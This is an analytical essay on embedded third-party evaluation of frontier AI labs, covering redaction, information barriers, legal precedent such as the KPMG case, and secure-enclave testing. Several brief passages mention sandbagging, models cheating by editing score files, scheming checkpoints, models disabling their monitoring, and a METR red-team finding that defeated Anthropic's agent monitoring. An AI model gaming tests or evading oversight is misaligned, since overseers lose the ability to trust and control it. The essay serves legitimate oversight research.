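All three evaluators can tell readers something about what is missing. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to its agreement. In the heavily redacted November report on AI's role in Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

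A table like this shows readers how much of the argument they have to take on trust, but they cannot tell from it whether they would have drawn the same conclusion. They might not have, since METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to NPR, the report still raised concern in the field about how close labs are to automating the development of more powerful models, and some people called for new regulation. An evaluator can evidently influence public debate without publishing most of its evidence, provided people trust its judgment.

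### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a lab also depend on its employees, who take risks when they share information. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also been involved in the investigation, and Wang had once led a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

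According to Chan, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It did not say what any of the three had done.

The researchers gave a different account for each person. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies in real time. They wrote that Korbak had made every effort to follow those policies as they then stood.

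Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang's case instead involved an email account that an executive had given her access to for recruiting. The IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and, by her account, reported this within minutes. The three also denied leaking information to the press about supposed new models that would be harder to monitor.

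OpenAI and the researchers disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers said that norms had shifted and that employees could no longer tell what they were allowed to share. An outsider cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies or OpenAI's evidence. Korbak may have shared something he should not have, and he may also have had good reason to think he was allowed to. A lab has to be able to discipline staff who give away secrets, even to a well-meaning evaluator. But if the company does not explain which disclosures were wrong, cautious employees may tell evaluators as little as possible.

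Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, and to keep its promise to embed evaluators. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to narrow outside access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the next month. The access it gave assessors was narrower than Altman had promised, though not necessarily because of the dismissals. Whatever prompted the list of approved employees, some of OpenAI's staff can at least see from it that they may talk to Apollo.

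### How the terms measure up

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18 lists five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. The signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want evaluators to be independent of the lab, keep full editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want labs to let embedded organisations say where their conclusions differ. The remaining conditions concern transparency, protection from retaliation, and the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

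Anthropic's terms with METR come close to meeting the condition on access, but OpenAI's do not, and Transluce says the same of its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The restriction on Slack is easier to defend than the one on talking to employees, because internal messages contain many secrets unrelated to safety. But OpenAI could probably give assessors access to its safety and monitoring teams' channels at much less risk.

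The letter allows redaction only through a time-limited process that protects critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Both labs have wider powers to redact. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a right to redact non-public information could in theory cover nearly all of its evidence.

The signatories also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues when evaluators publish unwelcome findings. Transluce mentions no such legal protection in its summary of its terms. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which helps. But the details of a larger assessment planned for early 2027 are not settled, so OpenAI could offer a critical evaluator less the second time. The letter's condition on retaliation covers only evaluators, though employees who talk to them may well feel they have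 more to lose after the dismissals at OpenAI.

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted terms that fall short of it. Transluce calls its pilot a first step. Evaluators have little bargaining power, and refusing would have left Transluce with no access at all. Charnock and colleagues note that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But inspectors in those industries mostly work for public authorities with a legal right to enter, whereas METR and Apollo need an invitation.

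The labs reply that embedded evaluation is very new. OpenAI told NPR that the practice has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and Anthropic also says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI presents its programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he argues, fairly it seems, that it clearly falls short of Altman's own pledge.

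Charnock and colleagues offer a more detailed model than the letter does. They propose that labs give evaluators any additional information they ask for unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. The lab could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions. A senior employee would be formally accountable for the lab's response, and the lab would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. They also want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because models and safeguards change too quickly for occasional visits.

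Continuous assessment would help evaluators notice when a lab's practices slip, but it would also expose them to far more confidential information. METR's pilot at Anthropic took three person-weeks. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will take about a hundred person-weeks if all six staff work full time, and a permanent team would use more than that every year. Its members would know the lab's plans almost as well as employees do, and could hardly move to a competitor without a long break. METR would probably need one permanent team for Anthropic and another for OpenAI, and protecting each lab's secrets would then depend on what the two teams told each other.

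## Information barriers inside an evaluation organisation

Banks, law firms and accountants that work for competing clients often use an information barrier, a set of rules and technical controls that stops one team from learning what another knows. METR has one too, and the version it described in February 2026 seems to be the most detailed published by any of the main AI evaluators. It mainly addresses careless leaks in conversation or through shared software, but limiting who knows what also makes deliberate leaks harder.

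### METR's policy

METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which restricts access to the people on a particular project. The levels cover its policy work, funding and relationships with labs as well as its access to models. Each document and Slack channel carries its level as a prefix, so employees can see how widely they may share it without relying on memory, which can be unreliable when they handle several labs' material. Employees can't share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it first, which guards against a mistyped address. METR also manages channel membership centrally, so a colleague can't mistakenly add the wrong person to a discussion.

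METR staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames. In METR's example, "playful-panda", they call the developer "playful-panda lab" even when both people in the conversation know which company it is. A stranger or a colleague from another project who overhears them learns only that METR is testing something. Staff who always use the codename also don't have to judge who might be listening. The protection is fairly weak because so few labs make frontier models. If the panda evaluation winds down in the week that one of them launches a model, any colleague can work out which lab and model the codename refers to.

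At METR, only the researchers assigned to an evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers. This keeps a striking result from spreading within METR and then outside it. METR also makes a secret copy of its code for each evaluation, because changes to the code can reveal findings too. If a researcher added a check for a new kind of cheating to the shared version, her colleagues could guess what the model had done. Both measures would limit what an attacker could get by breaking into METR's systems.

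The other measures concern what staff say. Someone at a party might ask them whether a lab's next model is any good, and they would have to answer almost immediately. METR therefore trains new staff one to one, with live mock questioning, and gives them standard replies. Staff may make specific points based on public information, for example that a lab's safety policy lacks some component, or that one lab's model outscored another's in METR's tests, but they should avoid sweeping comparisons.

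METR also warns staff about more mundane sources of leaks, such as meeting rooms with poor soundproofing and calendar entries whose names appear on the display outside the door. It logs slips and near-misses and reviews them afterwards, which may help prevent future leaks. The log depends on people admitting their lapses, and METR encourages them to do so in a dedicated channel.

### What other evaluators have published

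Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) starts every new project at the highest level of secrecy and requires staff to justify lowering it. METR might copy this rule, which prevents leaks caused by someone forgetting to classify a secret. Apollo gives sensitive information to as few people as practical, but it describes no barrier between teams working for different labs. It invites partners worried about intellectual property to ask for details of its security programme, so a lab may know more about Apollo's arrangements than the public does.

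SecureBio has tested unreleased OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and has also worked with Anthropic, so it too holds confidential information from two rival labs. Its published principles mostly cover how it keeps its tests from the labs, by withholding a private set of tasks and reporting only overall scores. They don't explain how it keeps one lab's information from the people testing another lab's model.

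Transluce does not appear to have published a comparable policy, but it said at its launch that it planned to open-source its tools and have outsiders vet them before using them inside labs. That would remove part of the problem, because an evaluator can run a public test on any lab's model without revealing another lab's secrets.

The UK AI Security Institute is harder to compare with these groups because it is a government body and can rely on official secrecy rules as well as its own procedures.

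FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* sets out the policy of another nonprofit that tests unreleased models. FAR.AI signs NDAs that often stop it from discussing those tests, but it refuses any agreement that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on public models. This is a good principle but can be difficult to follow, because a researcher who has just tested a lab's next model may struggle to discuss the current one without hinting at what is coming.

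### What barriers cannot do

An information barrier limits what people share with each other, so it cannot stop a researcher who finishes evaluating Lab A in March from using what they learned there when they start on Lab B in April. METR has red-teamed agent monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the same people did both exercises, they would have remembered at the second lab what had worked at the first, and codenames could not have prevented that. If different people did them, either the second team worked without the first team's experience or METR shared it with them.

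A small evaluator can't easily staff both sides of an information barrier. In November 2026 METR listed 27 technical staff, and its team inside Anthropic has six members. METR would need 30 people to have a team of that size for each of the five labs it has worked with. The UK's AI Security Institute is better placed because it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world.

Even with separate teams, the same few senior people in a small organisation are likely to review reports on every lab, assign staff and settle arguments over redactions. They can pass information between teams without stating it. A reviewer who knows that Lab A's monitoring failed will ask harder questions about Lab B's, and Lab B may wonder why. Some projects also require people with access to more than one lab's information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four labs in one document, so at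 least some of its writers had to know about all four.

Staff can also reveal confidential information through what they deny or decline to discuss. METR warns its staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". Suppose a journalist asks every month whether an evaluator is testing a certain lab's new model. If the evaluator says "no" whenever it isn't and "no comment" whenever it is, the journalist can infer that "no comment" means yes. A standard reply prevents this only if staff also use it when they have nothing to hide. The barrier itself can reveal information too. If an evaluator tells Lab B that its best specialist in monitoring is unavailable until June, Lab B may guess that she has been working for a rival.

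### Prince Jefri Bolkiah v KPMG

English courts have had to decide how good an information barrier needs to be. The leading case is *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court of appeal for civil cases.

KPMG, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited the Brunei Investment Agency since 1983. The agency manages the Brunei government's reserves, and Prince Jefri, the Sultan's youngest brother, chaired it for many years. Between 1996 and 1998 KPMG also worked for the prince on a major lawsuit. Its forensic accountants interviewed witnesses and prepared ideas for cross-examination, and they learned what he owned, where it was and which companies he held it through. KPMG had 168 people work for him, for fees of about £4.6 million.

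The prince then fell out of favour, and KPMG stopped working for him. About two months later, in July 1998, the agency asked KPMG to trace large sums that had left the agency's funds, some of which might have gone to the prince, and KPMG accepted without telling him.

KPMG did keep anyone who held the prince's confidential information off the new team. The team's London office was a restricted-access room with its own file servers, in a different building from the forensic accountants. KPMG deleted its electronic records of the earlier work, and its solicitors kept the paper ones. The solicitors also interviewed the new team, whose members swore that they knew none of the prince's secrets. Still, 11 of the roughly 50 people on the new project had done some work for him, and the solicitors could not trace 23 former employees who had worked on his affairs.

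The Lords ordered KPMG to stop the investigation, though it could remain the agency's auditor. Lord Millett, who gave the main judgment, said the former client must show that the firm holds his confidential information, and that it may be relevant to work for someone whose interests may be adverse to his own. The firm must then show that there is no risk of the information reaching the people who do the new work. According to the case summary *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*, the risk has to be real, but it "need not be substantial". The Lords refused to weigh a small risk against the interests of the firm and its new client, as KPMG had wanted.

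This test is demanding, but there is a good reason to put the burden on the firm. Lord Hope, another of the judges, pointed out that it may be very difficult to prove afterwards how information got out or who passed it on. A lab that suspected an evaluator of using its secrets while working for a rival would have the same difficulty.

KPMG's barrier failed partly because the firm had set it up for the occasion, within a single department. Both teams were large, their members came and went, and they were used to working with one another. Lord Millett assumed that information moves around a firm unless special measures stop it, and he wanted the barrier to be an established part of the firm's organisation. He contrasted this with the financial services industry, where good practice requires standing barriers between departments, according to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy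 of Chinese Walls* (1999).

A few months later, in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), a High Court judge applied the test to a much smaller group. The accounting firm Robson Rhodes had been helping investors in the Lloyd's insurance market sue another firm, PKF, when the two firms decided to merge. Only four professionals at Robson Rhodes had worked on the case, and one had since left. One investor gave evidence that "even an innocent answer, or a silence" from these professionals could help PKF.

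Mr Justice Laddie thought a barrier put up late could be good enough, and that the crucial question was whether it would work. He did not make the investors describe how a leak might happen, since nobody can predict how people will make mistakes. He allowed the merger but barred the three remaining team members from any building where people involved in PKF's side of the dispute worked. He also banned professional contact between the two groups until the litigation ended, which would probably take 12 to 18 months, but saw no need to ban social contact.

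### Would an evaluator pass the test?

If Lab A asked an English court to stop the evaluator from testing Lab B's model, it could easily show that the evaluator holds Lab A's confidential information. That information would be relevant if Lab B trains its models in a similar way. The two labs compete, so their interests may well be adverse. The evaluator would then have to prove that its information barrier works.

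If the evaluator's policy resembled METR's, it would have one advantage over KPMG, because its barrier would have existed before the conflict arose. In other respects it might do worse. KPMG's forensic accounting department had more than 100 staff, roughly four times as many as METR's technical team, and the Lords still thought that its staff worked too closely together. If the researcher who found Lab A's flaw joined the Lab B team, the evaluator would have no barrier. If she did not, it would still have to show that no information about Lab A had reached that team through senior reviewers or shared tests.

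METR's security certification would be of limited help. Its SOC 2 Type I report covers whether its controls were suitably designed as of a certain date. A Type II report, which Apollo Research is working towards, also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period. That comes closer to answering Mr Justice Laddie's question, though neither kind of report can rule out a careless remark.

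However, the comparison with KPMG is somewhat unfair to evaluators. KPMG had done much of the work a lawyer would do for the prince, and then helped to investigate him. According to the Law Gazette, one of the judges said his ruling should not affect accountants' other work, particularly audits. KPMG audited between a fifth and a quarter of listed companies in the United Kingdom, many of which must have competed with one another.

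English law is also less strict about agents who openly serve competitors. According to Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind*, a client who knows that an estate agent or stockbroker also acts for rivals accepts this, but the agent must keep each client's information confidential. METR lists its partner labs on its website, so none of them could claim not to know that it works with their rivals. Most of the labs are American, though, and an English ruling would not bind an American court. A lab that wants stricter separation can ask for it in the contract.

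The government's request for advice may resemble the KPMG case more closely than the work for Lab B does. KPMG learned the secrets of its client Prince Jefri and then helped a public body investigate him. Advising on general monitoring rules is a milder version of this, since the rules would bind every lab. But if the government hired the evaluator to investigate Lab A specifically, Lab A would have a complaint very similar to Prince Jefri's.

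Applying the strict test to every evaluation would also harm safety. KPMG argued that few other firms had the skills and resources to replace it, but the Lords still stopped it from doing the work. If a court likewise stopped the evaluator from testing Lab B's model, a dangerous flaw might go unnoticed. The rule for agents who openly serve competitors therefore seems a better default for ordinary testing. The strict test makes sense when an evaluator investigates a former client on someone else's behalf, or when its staff have learned how a lab trains its models.

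### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Information barriers can't make people forget what they have learned, so some professions restrict where people may work next. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client. Charnock and colleagues cite both rules as precedents for protecting AI labs' secrets. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction.

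The banking and auditing rules are designed mainly to discourage an examiner from going easy on a company that might soon employ her. They don't stop her from examining its competitor the following week, which is what worries the labs. Nuclear inspection is a closer precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, needs a state's consent to each inspector it designates, partly to protect industrial secrets. OpenAI has a similar right to approve Transluce's staff. However, a state or lab could use such a right to keep out the toughest inspectors.

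Charnock and colleagues point out that a lab's own employees may be able to move directly to a competitor, so an evaluator under a strict cooling-off rule could pose less of a risk than they do. A lab has a weak case for making evaluators wait a year if its own researchers can leave for a rival immediately.

Rotation takes people off a client after a fixed time, before they become too close to it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the lead partner on an American public company's audit must step aside after five years. But rotation makes secrets harder to keep, because each newcomer learns them and each person who leaves still knows them. The changing membership of KPMG's teams was one reason the Lords did not trust its barrier.

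Combining staff rotation with separate teams for each lab would require many people in a field with few experts. Suppose METR wanted six people inside each of two labs at all times, replaced them every four months, and made them wait a year before they entered a lab again. Each post would need four people in turn, so the 12 posts would need 48 people, but METR has 27 technical staff. Two permanent teams without rotation would need 12 people, which is still nearly half of METR's technical staff.

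OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors includes cooling-off periods, and it would make sense to base their length on what each person has seen. Someone who has only tested a model's answers may not need to wait once the model is released. Someone who has studied a lab's training methods could stay away from rivals' training for a year but still test their finished models. The English judges similarly tailored their orders, letting KPMG go on auditing the agency and ending the restrictions on Robson Rhodes's staff when the litigation ended. Labs could shorten the waits further by using secure computing to let evaluators run tests without seeing the most sensitive material.

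## Testing a model without seeing its secrets

Contracts and information barriers limit what an evaluator does with a lab's secrets, but some technical arrangements keep many of those secrets from the evaluator. The evaluator can send prompts to the model and receive answers through a programming interface (API), or send its test to the lab to run. It can also work on devices that the lab controls and take no copies away. Both sides can also use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read.

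| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What the evaluator never sees | What someone must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | The evaluator's prompts | Answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Weights, code and training data | The lab, to serve the right model and not keep the prompts |
| Test run by the lab | The whole test, with marking instructions | Scores, perhaps transcripts | The model itself | The lab, to run the test properly and report every result |
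| Lab-managed device | The evaluator's staff and tools | Notes and results that the lab has screened | Whatever the lab keeps off the device | The evaluator's staff, who remember what they read |
| Secure enclave | The encrypted model and the encrypted test | Results that both sides agreed to release | Weights and the secret parts of the lab's code | The chip maker, the enclave's software and whoever checks the proof of what ran |

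### Programming interfaces

Most outside testing of frontier models goes through an API. The weights stay on the lab's servers, but the model's outputs can still reveal confidential details. Some interfaces return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that an evaluator could use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. A lab can withhold log-probabilities, but they help evaluators measure more accurately.

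Remote access creates a second risk, because anyone who steals the evaluator's credentials gets the evaluator's access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, lists stolen credentials among seven security risks of outside testing and divides the countermeasures between labs and evaluators. The key that attackers stole from METR in March 2026 gave access only to public models. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more dangerous.

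An API does little to protect the evaluator, since the lab receives every prompt in plain text.

### Why test questions have to stay secret

An evaluator that serves several labs often wants to give their models the same test so that it can compare them. If one lab's model has trained on the questions, the comparison is worthless for its rivals too. The evaluator then has to write a new test and run it on every model.

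A lab can train on test questions by accident if prompts from an evaluation end up in logs that it later uses for training. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. A lab can promise not to log the prompts, but the evaluator has no easy way to check. A lab could also cheat deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer might train a model to underperform on particular tests, or to behave safely only on them.

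One defence is to hold some questions back. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps some prompts for its AILuminate safety test in reserve, and no model has ever processed them. But once an evaluator sends a reserve prompt through an API, it has to assume the lab may have a copy.

### Lab-run tests and lab-managed devices

When the lab runs the test, it gets all the questions at once, and the evaluator learns very little about the model beyond the results. This approach makes most sense where a lab would otherwise refuse all access. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo Research proposed this approach in July 2026 for mid-training checkpoints. Apollo expects signs of scheming to appear partway through training and then disappear from view before the final version, which is the one everybody tests.

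Apollo's work on OpenAI's o3 suggests that checkpoints can differ a great deal. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint from a training run sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. A lab could run a fixed set of such tests on many checkpoints without letting outsiders query any of them. However, outside evaluators could not then follow up on a strange answer, and the lab could leave out any score it disliked.

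Apollo also wants evaluators to be able to probe checkpoints freely and read raw chains of thought in bulk. It suggests doing this on developer-controlled machines that limit how much data can leave. OpenAI's on-site environment for Transluce is similar. In their paper on embedded assessment, Charnock and colleagues point to a precedent in patent lawsuits, where reviewers read the other side's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices. The reviewers cannot make copies, and the other side logs every inspection. These controls work well for a million lines of code, which nobody can memorise, but much less well for a training method that can be described in a sentence.

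Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read material too sensitive to share and give the auditors a summary. *Auditor in a box* proposes putting an open-source model inside a secure enclave to do similar work, so that both sides could verify which model did the reading. The evaluator would have to rely on that model to notice what matters, but METR found that AI agents were often unreliable when it used them to analyse the Hugging Face incident.

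### How a secure enclave works

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who do not trust the company whose computers they rent. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. But encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave copies the secrets out, so each party needs to know exactly what software is running before sending any data.

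Remote attestation provides that proof. It has little in common with the attestations that OpenAI gives Apollo, in which the company vouches for something an employee said. Remote attestation is a record that the hardware signs, and it covers only which software is running. As Trask and colleagues describe it, the process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signature.
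2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes.
3. The chip signs a report that contains these fingerprints, a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, and a new public key for encrypting messages to the enclave. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
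4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. If the source code is public, it can build the software itself and calculate what the fingerprints should be. The lab makes the same checks.
5. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts its test and the lab encrypts its model, so that only the enclave can read them.

The proof identifies the code but does not show that it is harmless, so both sides have to read and approve it first. But the lab's code for running the model may be a trade secret, and so may the evaluator's code for marking the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as addition, that cannot send data out. The evaluator can then be confident that the lab's hidden code will not leak its questions,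 even though it cannot tell what that code computes.

An enclave can also show which model was tested, whereas an evaluator using an API has to trust the lab about this. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype, described in *Attestable Audits*, that publishes a signed record linking the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. A customer could later check that the model answering their questions is the one the evaluator tested. If Lab A changed its model between the test and the launch, the fingerprints would no longer match.

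### Two trials

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic. In place of secrets, the trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute for the transfers and the computation. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its questions.

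Beers and Toner (2025) concluded in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that companies could no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. Their conclusion was premature because neither side had put a real secret into the enclave.

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage leads, did use real secrets. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model Google had released in 2025, on reserve prompts from AILuminate. The prompts covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts. According to MINT Research, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its run, then gave Google a confidential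 report. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned only that the method works.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That is probably true, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Google owned the model and the cloud that ran it, and Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The engineers found it too hard to run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its questions. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. An evaluator with more sensitive questions, such as a government testing for knowledge of nuclear weapons, might prefer a third company's cloud and an independent verifier.

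Even a well-designed enclave can have security flaws. Before Meta launched an enclave system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI, the security firm Trail of Bits found several vulnerabilities that compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta fixed. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input the attestation does not measure can become a vulnerability.

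### What it costs

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their system below 5%, based on NVIDIA's tests of the chip and not on the trial itself. The overhead depends heavily on the hardware and on how closely the evaluator wants to examine the model. Schnabl and colleagues used ordinary processors instead of graphics chips (GPUs), which made a small model about 100 times slower and about 22 times as expensive to run. The enclave roughly doubled that cost.

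McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report a more relevant measurement, although they work for a company that sells enclave services. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs in an enclave. Ordinary use of a model is about 5–7% slower in an enclave, but recording the model's activations (its internal calculations as it produces each word) was 33–38% slower. This is because the recording tool makes the main processor send instructions to the GPUs one at a time instead of in a batch, and the enclave must encrypt each exchange. The slowdown is inconvenient but small compared with the staff time that an embedded assessment takes.

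Here too, the main limit is people's time. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing as the main bottleneck, so a standard contract and a standard set of approved software would help more than faster chips. The American institute, CAISI, may contribute to this. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), CAISI and OpenMined will research confidential evaluation together, and their findings will inform voluntary standards.

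### What evaluators miss

An evaluator that sees less of a model is more likely to miss a dangerous capability. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the evaluator sees only what the model writes, from grey-box access to some of its internals and white-box access to all of them, including the ability to train the model further. A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because something suppresses the ability, and its answers alone may not show which. More access also helps evaluators avoid overstating a danger, but it gives them more information that they could leak.

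Enclaves could ease this trade-off by letting evaluators examine a model's internals without receiving its weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for this, with limits on how much data can leave the enclave. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

Even the deepest test of a model will not find a problem in the company around it. When METR red-teamed Anthropic's monitoring on site, it found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify internal agents' activity, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with access only through an API or an enclave would almost certainly have missed it.

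Lab A's flaw is somewhere in between. To reproduce it, a sealed enclave would need to contain convincing imitations of the monitoring software and the open internet. The evaluator might then see the behaviour but would not learn about the training method behind it.

### What stays exposed

These methods are best at protecting trade secrets. An evaluator that has only queried Lab A's model cannot reveal how Lab A trained it, so the evaluator's staff would have a much stronger case for starting work on Lab B's model right away.

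Only the enclave protects the evaluator's know-how to a comparable degree. It would remove one difficulty in testing Lab B's model, because Lab B could no longer find the test in its logs. But Lab A's contract might still forbid the evaluator from using the test on Lab B's model, and Lab B would still know that some test had been run.

An evaluator that finds a way past a model's refusals inside an enclave, and can read the answers, leaves with a working method for bypassing the model's safeguards. Keeping the test questions secret prevents the lab from training on them, but it also prevents the lab from learning the method and fixing the weakness unless the evaluator discloses it. Disclosing the method reveals part of the evaluator's test.

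None of the four arrangements can hide the result from the evaluator, because producing a result is the purpose of the test. Whether it uses an API or an enclave, the evaluator learns that Lab A has a new model and what the model did, so market-sensitive facts and hazards remain exposed. The two sides could agree to release less, such as only whether the model scored above a danger threshold. But a rival or an investor might want to know exactly that, and an evaluator that receives only a "yes" or "no" cannot read the transcripts to find out whether the test went wrong.

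## Comparing rival labs with knowledge gained from each

An evaluator learns the results of its own tests, however little else a lab lets it see. If it works for several labs, it can compare their results, which no lab can do for itself. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does. If METR reached that level of understanding at two or three rival labs, it would know more about the state of the industry than any of those labs.

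Only an evaluator that has seen several labs can tell whether one lab's monitoring is unusually weak. But it has to decide what information from one lab it may use when evaluating another, and how to publish a comparison without revealing each lab's secrets.

### What an evaluator may reuse

METR restricts facts about unreleased models much more tightly than its own tasks and infrastructure, which are fairly widely available to its staff. A researcher can therefore bring a better prompt or a harder task to the next lab. Labs have little reason to object, since they all get a more skilled evaluator.

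Evaluators often improve their methods because of what they find. If a model cheats by editing the file that records its score, the evaluator will check that file in every later test. The check is a method, but anyone who knows which model the evaluator was testing when it added the check can guess that the model cheated.

Some of the knowledge in the Lab A case is clearly general, and some clearly isn't. Any good evaluator knows that long tasks can bring out behaviour that doesn't appear in short ones. Checking whether a model switches off its monitoring is also a fairly obvious idea by now. In October 2026 METR publicly warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools for observing these systems as critical to security. The evaluator would have had good reason to run this check on Lab B's model even if it had never worked with Lab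 A.

The style of request that triggers the behaviour is harder to classify. The evaluator found it through its own skill, but it works because of how Lab A trained the model. The evaluator's suspicion of Lab B is more clearly off limits, because it depends on knowledge of a training method that the evaluator got only from Lab A's engineers.

A sensible rule would be to reuse a test if a competent evaluator who had never seen Lab A would have had good reason to run it. A general check for disabled monitoring meets that standard, but a test for the specific trigger probably doesn't. The evaluator could also run the general check on every lab's models, so that Lab B would learn nothing about Lab A from being tested. Strict contract terms like OpenAI's might still forbid this. Whether to warn Lab B directly is a separate question about disclosing hazards.

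Publication removes part of the difficulty, because the more a lab lets an evaluator publish, the less the evaluator's staff have to keep secret. In March 2026, METR published an account of its attack on Anthropic's monitoring. It could then use anything in that account at OpenAI, which could also read it, and only the unpublished details stayed confidential.

### The lab tested second

METR's attacks on the two labs' monitoring also show why comparisons can be unfair. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, while one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. METR published the OpenAI results in October. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

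If the OpenAI exercise had turned up twice as many weaknesses as the Anthropic one, this would not show that OpenAI's monitoring was worse. OpenAI faced two attackers instead of one, and METR had gained several months of experience between the exercises. But OpenAI also had the chance to read about Anthropic's weaknesses and fix similar ones before its own exercise began. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

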